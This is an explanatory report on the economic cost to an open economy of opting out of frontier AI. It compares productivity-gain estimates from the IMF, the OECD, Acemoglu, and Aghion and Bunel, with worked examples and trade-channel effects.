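# Opting Out of Frontier AI: What It Costs a Country That Stays in the World Economy

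## What it means for a country to opt out of frontier AI

A country opts out of frontier AI when its government decides not to build, host or use the most capable general-purpose AI models, or not to join international agreements about them. A few firms, almost all in the United States and China, make these models. Every other government has to work out whether to obtain them, on what terms, and what it gives up if it does not. A country that exports goods, buys foreign components and borrows on world markets will feel the effects of other countries' AI even if nobody at home uses it, so the consequences of opting out depend partly on decisions made abroad.

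### Frontier AI and who makes it

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, whereas a narrow system might only play chess or rank search results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI" and sets no threshold. The models that count as frontier AI therefore change every few months, and a law against using them would need a cut-off that the usual definition does not supply.

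Compute means the chips, software and data centres that AI needs. Developers use it to train a model, and whoever runs the finished model uses more of it for every answer. A country that never trains a model still relies on somebody's compute each time a resident asks a chatbot a question. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

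An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates this from open source, which adds the training data and code. For a government worried about dependence, the attraction of open weights is that no foreign ministry can recall a copy already sitting on a local machine. (The machine is another matter, since its chips almost certainly came from abroad.)

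At the end of 2026 the best models are American and closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's own service. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third on its general index, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Kimi was at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A country that refuses the closed American systems but runs Kimi therefore stays close to the frontier, at least on benchmark scores.

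Other countries do train models. South Korea's science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese systems. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

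### Four ways of staying out

Most countries do not build frontier AI, but that is a poor guide to how much their people use AI. Norway has no frontier developer, yet 48.6% of its working-age population used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The American figure was 31.3%, which ranked 21st, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Microsoft derives these shares from its own telemetry, adjusted for device markets and internet access. Because it counts any generative AI product, the shares measure how widely people use AI but not how much of that use involves frontier AI.

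A government can also decline to host data centres, since people can use models over the internet that run on another continent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Singapore therefore has fewer than 543, yet its share of AI users, 63.4%, is double the American share. Because Singapore hosts some data centres, it is weaker evidence for what happens in a country that hosts none. But Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* reports Microsoft's general conclusion that a country can adopt AI rapidly without either frontier models or data centres at home. A country can also host data centres without building frontier models, as in Abu Dhabi, where one for OpenAI's Stargate project was under construction in late 2025.

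Opting out of using AI is harder to illustrate, because low use and refusal look the same in the data. Kun.uz's *Global AI adoption report places Uzbekistan near bottom* (2026) puts the share of Uzbeks using AI at the end of 2025 at 6.3%. That figure is not evidence of a government decision, since poor connections, cost and language could all produce it. The United States is a better example of a country whose use of AI doesn't match its role in building and hosting it, though the difference is only one of degree. It leads the world in building and hosting, but twenty economies have a larger share of users. A state could technically go further, for example by leasing land and power to foreign data centres while forbidding its own ministries and banks to use the AI hosted there.

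A country can also stay out of international agreements on AI, which is a separate choice from whether it builds, hosts or uses AI. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for minerals, chips, compute and models, had 24 signatories by September 2026. China is not one of them, though it builds, hosts and uses AI. In July it launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has no frontier developer, joined both.

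The phrase "opting out" is close to useless on its own in an argument about costs, because a country can easily do one of the four without the others. Refusing to build frontier models may save money, while refusing to use them gives up whatever productivity they would have brought. Refusing to sign an agreement may cost nothing until the signatories decide to treat outsiders worse.

### Chosen and imposed opt-outs

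A country may also go without frontier AI because of someone else's decision. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. Restrictions on inputs such as chips, data and capital work more slowly. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) describes how the United States has made it harder for China to develop advanced AI by limiting its access to these inputs, and asks whether this is a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, meaning one that benefits one country at another's expense.

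A government that chooses to opt out of frontier AI can pick which sectors to include, keep exceptions for hospitals or the tax office, and reverse the decision if the harm becomes too great. An imposed cut-off comes on the supplier's schedule, after firms have rebuilt their work around the product. It probably does more damage in the first months, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a planned exit. It may also understate the long-term losses, because withdrawals have so far been short, and a country that stays out for ten years loses things it would not lose in three weeks.

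Many cases fall between choosing to abstain and being cut off. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects mainly to the suggestion that Europe should pay almost anything for the newest American models, and less to the claim that it needs them. If Europe followed that advice and went without some of them, it would be making its own choice, but in response to terms set by the seller. A poor country that lacks the electricity, skills or money for AI has neither chosen to abstain nor been denied access. Counting it as an opt-out would attribute the costs of poverty to a policy that nobody adopted.

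### What governments are doing

Few governments describe their policy as opting out. Gazzane's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated public investment in compute. A strategy is easy to publish, so the number of countries making that investment is probably the better guide to how many are seriously attempting sovereign AI, meaning national control over some of the models, compute, data and rules they depend on.

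*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compares the approaches of middle powers. These are states with some economic or diplomatic weight but without the AI industry of the United States or China. Some want their own models. In South Korea, domestic consortia are competing for public support. Japan backs Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster would have about 27,500 American-designed chips. Other governments prefer to pool their money and build models together.

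A different group looks for a chokepoint, a position in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The model is Taiwan's bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s. Europe, Japan and South Korea already supply lithography machines, specialised materials and memory chips that American firms need. Winter-Levy and colleagues favour this course for countries that can manage it, because they think such leverage would be useful in nearly every future they consider, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

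Fast adoption has produced the most visible results. In the United Arab Emirates, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 64% at the end of 2025 to 70.1% in March 2026. Some governments focus instead on training researchers or attracting them from abroad. Aaronson describes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as trying to buy their way into the top tier of producers with both expertise and capital. A few governments are betting on new technical directions. According to the Carnegie comparison, many "have yet to make serious moves of any kind".

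That last group comes closest to opting out, though by default rather than by decision. The Carnegie paper argues that the right course depends on how fast AI advances and on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Doing nothing could turn out well if progress is slow and the gap is small, but that would be luck, and the paper warns that countries waiting for certainty may find it too late to act.

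Complete independence, the opposite extreme, is not available either. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though she does not think they must therefore depend on the United States or China. Chatham House goes further and holds that even those two countries cannot be self-sufficient. In practice, countries therefore build some AI, buy a good deal of it and refuse some, so it is awkward to ask what "abstaining" costs as if it were a single policy.

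### The cost of abstaining, compared with what?

The cost to a country of going ten years without frontier AI is the difference between its income if it abstains and its income otherwise, so it depends on what the alternative is. One alternative is full participation, with a frontier developer of its own. Another is buying access from abroad, which Leicht recommends in *Import Imperatives* as the narrow path between assuming that AI will arrive somehow and trying to build it at home. A third is a world in which nobody has the technology. People who complain that AI has made a country poorer are usually comparing the present with that world.

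Two economic terms help distinguish these. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually model AI as raising it. The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports; when they fall, the same quantity of exports buys fewer imports.

In this example with invented numbers, a small open economy, one that trades at world prices it cannot influence, has an income of 100. Full use of frontier AI would raise its productivity enough to add 10 to its income. A buyer with an AI access of 0.8 obtains 80% of that potential gain, or 8, and pays 2 in fees to foreign suppliers. A full participant gets the whole 10, plus 1 from selling AI abroad after covering the cost of its models. AI in other countries lowers the price of this economy's exports, and the worse terms of trade reduce its income by 2 whatever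 it does at home, so abstaining leaves it with 98.

| Comparison | Income in the comparison | Income when abstaining | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full participation | 109 | 98 | 11 |
| Buying from abroad | 104 | 98 | 6 |
| Nobody has the technology | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The same country loses 11, 6 or 2 from the same decision, depending on the comparison. If foreign AI instead makes imports cheaper, so that the terms of trade add 1 to income rather than subtract 2, every income rises by 3 except the one in the world without AI. The first two losses are still 11 and 6, but the third becomes a gain of 1, so the abstaining country is better off than if AI had never been invented.

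The terms of trade cancel out of the first two comparisons because a small country's own decision does not move world prices. (In practice they would not cancel completely, since a country that adopts AI also changes what it exports.) A government deciding whether to use AI should therefore look at the first two rows, and in most cases at the second, because few states could have become full participants. The last row measures how other countries' adoption has affected the country. A small country cannot create a world without AI by abstaining, but the figure would matter to a government negotiating a joint limit or asking for compensation.

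Comparing abstaining with full participation does not always make abstaining look most costly. If building national models lost the country 6 instead of earning it 1, full participation would yield 102. Abstaining would then cost only 4 compared with full participation, but 6 compared with buying.

Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes a case in which the abstainer ends up well below 100. A middle power could lose the jobs that AI abroad can do while getting little benefit from AI at home, and it could not easily tax the foreign developers to make up the loss. Leicht argues this without giving an estimate, but the case shows why an economy that sells automatable services to the world cannot simply stay as it is.

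The comparison with buying also assumes a willing seller. When government policy divides trade, technology, data and investment into rival blocs, this fragmentation can raise the price of access or attach political conditions to it. If the fees in the example rose from 2 to 8, buying would leave the country with 98, the same as abstaining.

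## How much income a country forgoes by not using AI

In the invented example above, full use of frontier AI added 10 to a national income of 100. Economists have tried to estimate the actual gain, mostly for the United States, and their estimates range from under 1% over ten years to about a third of GDP by 2030. Several of the low and mid-range estimates use the same short formula, so it is fairly easy to see which inputs cause the disagreement.

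### From tasks to national income

The formula starts from tasks, meaning pieces of work such as checking an invoice or answering a customer. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives it from a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in the study of productivity. According to the theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving times that activity's share of GDP. If an activity that makes up 5% of GDP becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. For AI this becomes:

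TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu's first term is the share of tasks that AI affects. Tasks exposed to AI, those where it could take over or speed up most of the work, account for about 20% of the American wage bill. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6%.

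The cost saving has two parts as well. Acemoglu takes from experiments that AI cuts the labour cost of an affected task by 27%. But wages are only part of what a task costs, since it also needs equipment and buildings, which the formula does not make any cheaper. He therefore multiplies by labour's share of value added in exposed work, 0.57:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

That is about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. (Multiplying only the first three numbers gives 1.2%.) In the first version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu treated 0.71% as an upper limit because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer, whereas much of the work still to come depends on context and has no obvious measure of success.

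If he is right, a country with an economy like America's would give up very little by refusing AI altogether. That 0.7% is about four months of growth at 2% a year.

### Why another estimate is ten times larger

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different inputs into the same formula and get a median gain of 6.8% over ten years.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
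| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour-cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The cost saving matters least. Acemoglu averaged the results of two studies, one of analysts and one of customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a third, of programmers, which found a gain of 55.8%. All three studies date from 2023, so they measured how much people gained from using models much weaker than today's.

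Aghion and Bunel make the stronger case on profitability. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The profitable share rises to about half within a decade if computing costs fall by 22% a year, the trend Aghion and Bunel use, and to about 80% if costs halve every year. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note, that the cost of using certain frontier models has fallen by over 99%. But firms that adopt AI also bear the cost of reorganising around it, which has not fallen as much.

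The exposure figure is the largest source of the gap and the least reliable number in the table. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of tasks, while the 60% comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities each occupation requires. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) follows the second approach and counts a job as highly exposed if it scores above the median on an index of AI exposure. A figure built this way measures how many people work in the more exposed half of occupations, not how much of their work AI can do. Replacing 60% with 20% and keeping Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives a gain of 2.3%.

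Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same data. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is based on the same classification of tasks as Acemoglu's work, but it finds about 42% of jobs exposed. It projects a gain of 1.5% over the next decade, according to Bove (2026).

Aghion and Bunel also estimated the gain without these inputs, by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Matching electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 percentage points a year, and matching American computing around 2000 would add 0.8. The comparison is loose, and electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories first had to change their layout. But it shows that a 6.8% gain over a decade would not be unusual for a technology of this kind.

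### The IMF model and its access variable

Neither estimate deals with a country that has less AI than the United States. Cerutti and colleagues, at the IMF, do so with a formula that scales the American gain up or down for each region of the world:

TFP gain = (exposure × preparedness, relative to the US) × access × US TFP gain

Exposure is the share of jobs that score above the median, as described earlier. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It runs from 0 to 1, and the United States scores 0.77, China 0.64 and low-income countries about 0.35. Access measures how freely a country can get the chips, data centres, data and foreign partnerships it needs for AI, and it equals 1 when nothing restricts them.

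The IMF economists use two values for the American productivity gain over ten years, 1.5% and 4.3%. The lower is about twice Acemoglu's estimate, and the higher is well below Aghion and Bunel's. The economists then feed the results into a model of the world economy in which regions trade, save and invest. In the model, GDP rises by more than productivity because firms in a more productive economy also add capital. World GDP is 1.3% higher after ten years with the low value and nearly 4% higher with the high one.

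| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low shock | High shock |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia and Central Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
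| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The paper's figures for the United States are not quite consistent. The introduction gives gains of 1.9% and 5.6%, while the results section gives the slightly lower figures in the table. A later summary by Cerutti and colleagues gives 5.4%.

All of these results assume full access everywhere. In a separate Limited AI Access scenario, run only with the high shock, the IMF economists set access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for every emerging economy except China, because export restrictions might keep chips and data from them. Gains in advanced economies and China change little. In the restricted countries, the GDP gain falls by around 1 percentage point on average, and emerging economies lose more than low-income ones because they were better prepared to use AI. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, compared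 with twice under full access.

The restricted countries would have gained about 3% with full access, so halving their productivity shock removes only about a third of that gain. The most likely reason is that they still trade with richer countries whose own AI gains are intact. If the relationship were linear, a country with no access at all would still gain roughly 1%. That is an extrapolation from one rounded average, and the IMF economists did not model a case with no access.

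### What a country loses at each level of access

To apply the formula to a single country, suppose its exposure multiplied by its preparedness is 70% of the same product for the United States. Italy is probably close to this, because its preparedness score is 0.62 and EU exposure, weighted by sector output, is a little under nine-tenths of the American level. With the IMF's high shock, which raises American TFP by 4.3%, the country's TFP gain is 0.7 × 4.3%, or about 3.0%, at full access, 1.5% at half access, and zero without access. The same calculation works with the other estimates of the American gain.

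| US TFP gain over ten years | Full access | Half access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Acemoglu) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1.5% (IMF, low) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 4.3% (IMF, high) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 6.8% (Aghion and Bunel) | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0 |

How much income a country loses by banning AI depends on how much access it would have had without the ban. If foreign export controls would have limited it to half access anyway, the ban costs it 1.5% of its income rather than 3.0%. Both figures are gross, because the formula leaves out what users pay foreign suppliers.

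The percentages are for the tenth year, but the country would also lose income in the years before it. In the IMF's high scenario, world TFP is 1.8% higher after five years, out of an eventual 2.4%. If the 3.0% arrived on the same schedule, the country would lose a total of about a fifth of one year's income over the decade. That schedule looks fast, given that the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026) put the share of American firms using AI at less than a fifth.

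The low estimates imply that a country could refuse only frontier AI and lose little income. They rest on experiments with 2023 models, and today's best open-weight models are far better than those. A country that banned the closed American models but let its firms run Kimi could therefore still gain almost all of Acemoglu's 0.7%. Refusing only the frontier is expensive if the newest systems add a lot beyond what slightly older free models can do, but none of the formulas includes that additional gain.

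The IMF formula also treats access as fixed, so a country at 0.5 never gets more than half the benefit. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which presents a task-based growth model, sketches an alternative for a country that lacks "the capacity (or will)" to build its own AI and imports it. In this sketch, the gap between AI's usefulness in the country and at the world frontier shrinks by a fraction each year. That fraction depends on openness to trade, foreign investment and the ability to absorb technology. If it were 20% a year, the gap would halve in about three and a half years. Partial access then looks more like a delay than a permanent loss, though a country with no openness at all stays where it is. The sketch includes no estimates for actual countries, so it cannot show which description is better.

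### Poorer countries have less to forgo at first

The IMF's 2.7% for low-income countries is probably too high for the next ten years. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), finds that people in low-income countries use ChatGPT about a tenth as much as people in high-income countries. Preparedness scores differ by much less. A formula that multiplies by an average score cannot account for people who gain nothing from AI, such as villagers without electricity or adults who cannot read.

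OECD economists project that AI will add as little as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to go with it. That adds up to between 0.5% and 3% over a decade. At the bottom of this range, banning frontier AI could have little effect on a country's income for years, though Chaar and colleagues expect AI to matter more in these countries later.

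A country that earns much of its foreign income from work such as customer support has more to lose by not using AI than its preparedness score suggests. The World Bank cites a study in which customer-support agents in the Philippines raised their productivity by 15% with an AI assistant.

It is also unclear how much the exposure measure adds. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that a similar measure strongly predicts AI adoption across countries on its own, but contributes essentially nothing once the regression includes income per person and the share of white-collar workers. This doesn't refute the IMF formula, because adoption is not the same as productivity. But exposure and preparedness both partly reflect how rich a country is, so multiplying them may exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries.

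### What the models leave out

Cerutti and colleagues list several omissions in their model. It has no unemployment, so workers displaced by AI find other jobs immediately. It has three broad sectors and leaves out the difficulty firms have in reorganising around a new technology. It also leaves out the slump in productivity that can precede the gains, as it did when factories moved from steam to electricity. These omissions probably make the estimated early gains from AI too large, and therefore the estimated early cost of abstaining too.

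Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The model measures exposure to AI by jobs, so it may miss gains from using AI in robots and other machines. The IMF economists raise this possibility for China, which has a large manufacturing sector and low measured exposure, and it would apply to Germany or South Korea too. The model also leaves out foreign ownership, so profits from AI stay in the region that produces them, and a country cannot earn any of them by holding shares abroad.

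The task formula's most important omission is AI that speeds up research. The formula gives a one-off gain. Once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, AI stops raising productivity, and a country that abstains is behind by a fixed percentage. Aghion and Bunel point out that if AI also helps to produce new ideas, it raises the growth rate itself, and the gap can keep widening for as long as the country stays out. They leave this effect out of their 6.8% because they see no good way to measure it. The IMF's later note, by Barhoumi and colleagues, covers research at much greater length. It describes models in which AI that automates AI research leads either to bounded gains or to explosive growth, depending on how strong the feedback is and how quickly returns diminish.

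A country that abstains from AI would still get many of the results of AI-assisted research through imports or published knowledge. A hospital, for example, can prescribe a drug without using the AI that helped discover it. But the country's own laboratories would lose the advantage of using AI, and the country would probably lose some of the profits.

### Estimates that assume stronger AI

Several 2026 estimates are higher than the IMF's. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) add up projected gains for 65 American industries and conclude that AI could contribute up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, or about 9% over a decade. Their method accounts for the Baumol effect, in which average growth slows as spending shifts towards activities that AI does not make cheaper, such as care work.

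The World Bank considers three scenarios for world productivity, which it assumes would grow by 0.8% a year without AI. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in the first scenario and 1 point in the second. In the third, productivity grows by 2.7% a year in total, matching the best decade on record for any economy. After ten years, world productivity would be about 6%, 10% and 21% above the baseline. The Bank calls these scenarios upper bounds and applies the same boost to rich and poor countries, so they are a poor guide to what a particular country would lose by not using AI.

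*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest range of estimates. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company that sells frontier AI. In the paper's modest scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy is growing by 15% a year. These gains arrive by 2030, whereas most of the gains cited earlier take ten years.

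Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as complements, meaning that an economy needs all of them and cannot replace the slow ones with more of the fast ones. The slow tasks therefore hold back growth. A law firm that drafts contracts in seconds, for example, still has to wait for the court. They also find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because laboratories still depend on physical work. They call this research effect a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

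Crudely applying the 70% from the earlier example to these GDP figures suggests that a country like Italy would forgo about 1%, 6% or 22% of its income by 2030. If the loss were 1%, a government could decide on other grounds, such as privacy or security. A 22% loss would be worse than most depressions, but it would happen because the country stood still while others grew, and its people might not experience it as a loss. GDP is also a poor measure of who gains. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of American income falls from 60% to 45%, and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI.

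The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The best evidence on how likely the large numbers are is a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in each group expects American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year by 2030, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists give a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Even in that scenario, experts expect growth of around 4% a year, far below 15%.

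Most of those surveyed expect AI to make a visible but ordinary difference to growth, with a small chance of a much larger one. A government that looks only at the median will underestimate the risk, because a 14% chance of a very large loss can add more to the expected loss than the most likely outcome does.

### A rich country that abstains alone

The IMF economists reduce access to AI only for poorer countries, which lose it together and against their will. A rich country such as Norway or South Korea would have to use the formula itself, as in the Italian example, to estimate the cost of opting out alone.

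The closest published case is that of governments that limit their own access to AI to gain more control over it. Mohanty's *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back* describes a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics that compares five policies, ranging from open use with safeguards to a requirement that the whole AI supply chain be in domestic hands. Under the strictest policy, firms adopt AI three to five years later, and adoption stays lower afterwards, because they pay more and have less choice. The lost output by 2035 is $58.2 billion for Japan, which Computer Weekly reports as a cumulative figure, and $54.7 billion for India.

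These are small sums. Mohanty puts Japan's direct costs under the same policy at $149.7 billion, or around 0.3% of GDP over the period, which would make the lost output about 0.1%. If the IMF's low shock were spread evenly over ten years, a four-year delay would cost a country like Japan about 0.4% of its GDP over the decade. Oxford Economics must therefore be assuming a smaller benefit from AI than the IMF's cautious case, or discounting future losses heavily. Because Japan does eventually adopt AI, the estimate of lost output is at best a lower limit for a country that never does.

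Another weakness is that most estimates count only AI's effects within a country, as a brief from SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, points out. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (2026) estimates income gains for OECD and G20 economies using a model that includes trade, through which AI use abroad also affects a country that abstains.

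## What trade passes on to a country that does not use AI

A country that does not use AI still trades with countries that do, so AI abroad changes what it pays for imports and what it earns from exports. If AI makes American software cheaper, firms in the abstaining country save money when they buy it. If AI lets foreign accountants cut their prices, the country's own accountants lose customers. The best available estimate is that these effects nearly cancel out for most rich countries. Opting out here means not using AI at all, because the trade models do not separate frontier AI from other AI.

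### Three channels

*AI meets trade*, a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, describes three channels through which AI in one country affects incomes in another.

A country that does not use AI still benefits from it through cheaper imports. When AI lowers a foreign supplier's costs, competition pushes its prices down, so households pay less for finished products and firms pay less for parts and services. A country gains most if it imports a lot of finance, software and professional services, which AI affects heavily, from countries that adopt AI fast.

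A country that does not use AI is hurt through its exports, because its exporters compete with foreign firms whose costs are falling and have to accept lower prices or lose orders. They can also lose customers at home, where imports are getting cheaper. The damage is greatest where buyers can easily switch suppliers or where AI has cut rivals' costs the most.

Through the learning channel, firms adopt AI that their trading partners use. For example, a retailer whose logistics supplier runs on AI may copy the supplier's stock-control system. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* finds that a 10% increase in trade in digitally deliverable services is associated with a 2.6% increase in cross-border citations between AI patents. This is only a correlation, and countries with strong technology industries probably do more of both. A country that forbids AI gets nothing from this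 channel while the ban lasts, because its firms are not allowed to use what they learn.

### Cheaper imports against cheaper exports

Suppose a country goes on producing and consuming exactly what it did before. It saves money on everything it imports and loses money on everything it exports. As a share of national income, the difference is:

change in real income ≈ import share × fall in import prices − export share × fall in export prices

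Take a country whose imports are worth 20% of its income and whose exports are worth 15%. (The numbers are invented.) AI abroad lowers its import prices by 10% and its export prices by 8%:

20% × 10% − 15% × 8% = 2.0% − 1.2% = 0.8%

The country is 0.8% richer without using any AI. Half of that gain comes from its trade deficit, which the example assumes foreigners will keep financing. If exports, like imports, were worth 20% of income, the gain would be 0.4%.

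The result depends heavily on what the country exports. Suppose the price of its exported goods falls by 5% and the price of its exported services, which AI affects more, falls by 20%. If services make up a fifth of exports, the average fall is the 8% used above. As the share of services rises, the gain shrinks and then becomes a loss.

| Services as a share of exports | Average fall in export prices | Change in real income |
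|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | +0.8% |
| 56% | 13.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 17% | −0.55% |

This is a first-order approximation, so it ignores changes in quantities. In practice, people buy more of whatever has become cheaper, which adds a little to the gain. Workers also leave shrinking export industries, and some spend time unemployed, which reduces the gain.

Prices fall more steeply in the example than in the OECD and Harvard study. Even in Luxembourg, an outlier, import and export prices fall by about 7.5% in the study's central scenario.

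### How the OECD and Harvard study works

The economists first estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each industry of each country over ten years. They use a version of the task formula from the previous section:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

They set the gain per task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experiments. The share of tasks exposed to AI depends on a country's mix of industries. With the language models of 2023, it ranges from 20% in India to 40% in Luxembourg. Including software built on those models raises the range to between just over 30% and 60%.

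The adoption figures are low because they cover only firms that use AI intensively in their core business. In 2024 that was about 4% of firms in the average OECD country, 0.2% in Mexico and 7% in Ireland. The economists project these shares along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 80%, and they base its speed on how fast older technologies spread. Ten years after these technologies became easy to use, electricity had reached 23% of American firms, computers and the internet about 40%, and mobile phones 60% of individuals.

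Every country follows the same curve but starts from a different point on it, so the gaps between countries widen for the first decade. If AI spreads at the speed of mobile phones, the United States starts from about 6% and adds 57 percentage points in ten years, while Chile starts from about 1% and adds 28.

In information technology services, for example, about 52% of tasks are exposed on the narrower measure. If adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.52 × 0.40, or 6.2%. Across the study's scenarios, the gains range from about 1% in farming and fishing to over 10% in finance and information technology.

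Adoption is the weakest input. Many countries have no comparable survey, so the economists predicted their adoption from income, internet use, education and research spending. They predicted that 0.04% of Indian firms use AI, but several surveys put Indian adoption well above the American level. They therefore also ran a version with Indian and Chinese adoption 50% above the American rate, which they use in most of their discussion. The figures for Mexico and Colombia are also predictions and could be too low as well. In one employer survey, firms in both countries reported using AI at rates closer to the American one.

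In the second step, the economists put the productivity gains into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 industries, using 2019 trade data. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and its customers in every country change what they buy and from whom. Workers can move between industries but not between countries, and capital stays in its industry. The economists then multiply the income gains by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts.

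In the central scenario, firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted computers and the internet, and exposure is calculated with the broader measure. AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, or 1% to 10% over the decade. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of the range, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. With slow adoption and the narrower exposure measure, the range is 0.03 to 0.4 points a year. With fast adoption, it is 0.2 to 1.2 points.

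### How much of the gain comes from abroad

*AI meets trade* divides each country's income gain into three parts:

change in real income = domestic contribution + foreign contribution + allocation effect

The domestic contribution comes from AI in the country's own industries. German households gain when AI makes German carmakers more productive, and also when it makes German chemicals cheaper for a Chinese plastics firm that supplies those carmakers. The foreign contribution comes from AI in industries abroad. If AI lowers the cost of Chinese steel, Turkish cars made with it get cheaper in Germany. To calculate both contributions, the economists weight each industry's productivity gain by how much of the country's consumption depends on that industry, directly or through supply chains.

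The allocation effect is the remaining effect, which arises as buyers switch to suppliers that have become cheaper. If every country's plastics industry uses AI except Turkey's, Turkish plastics firms lose sales, and their workers move to other jobs that may pay less. The foreign contribution corresponds roughly to the import term in the simple formula, and the allocation effect to the export term, but the allocation effect also includes sales lost at home.

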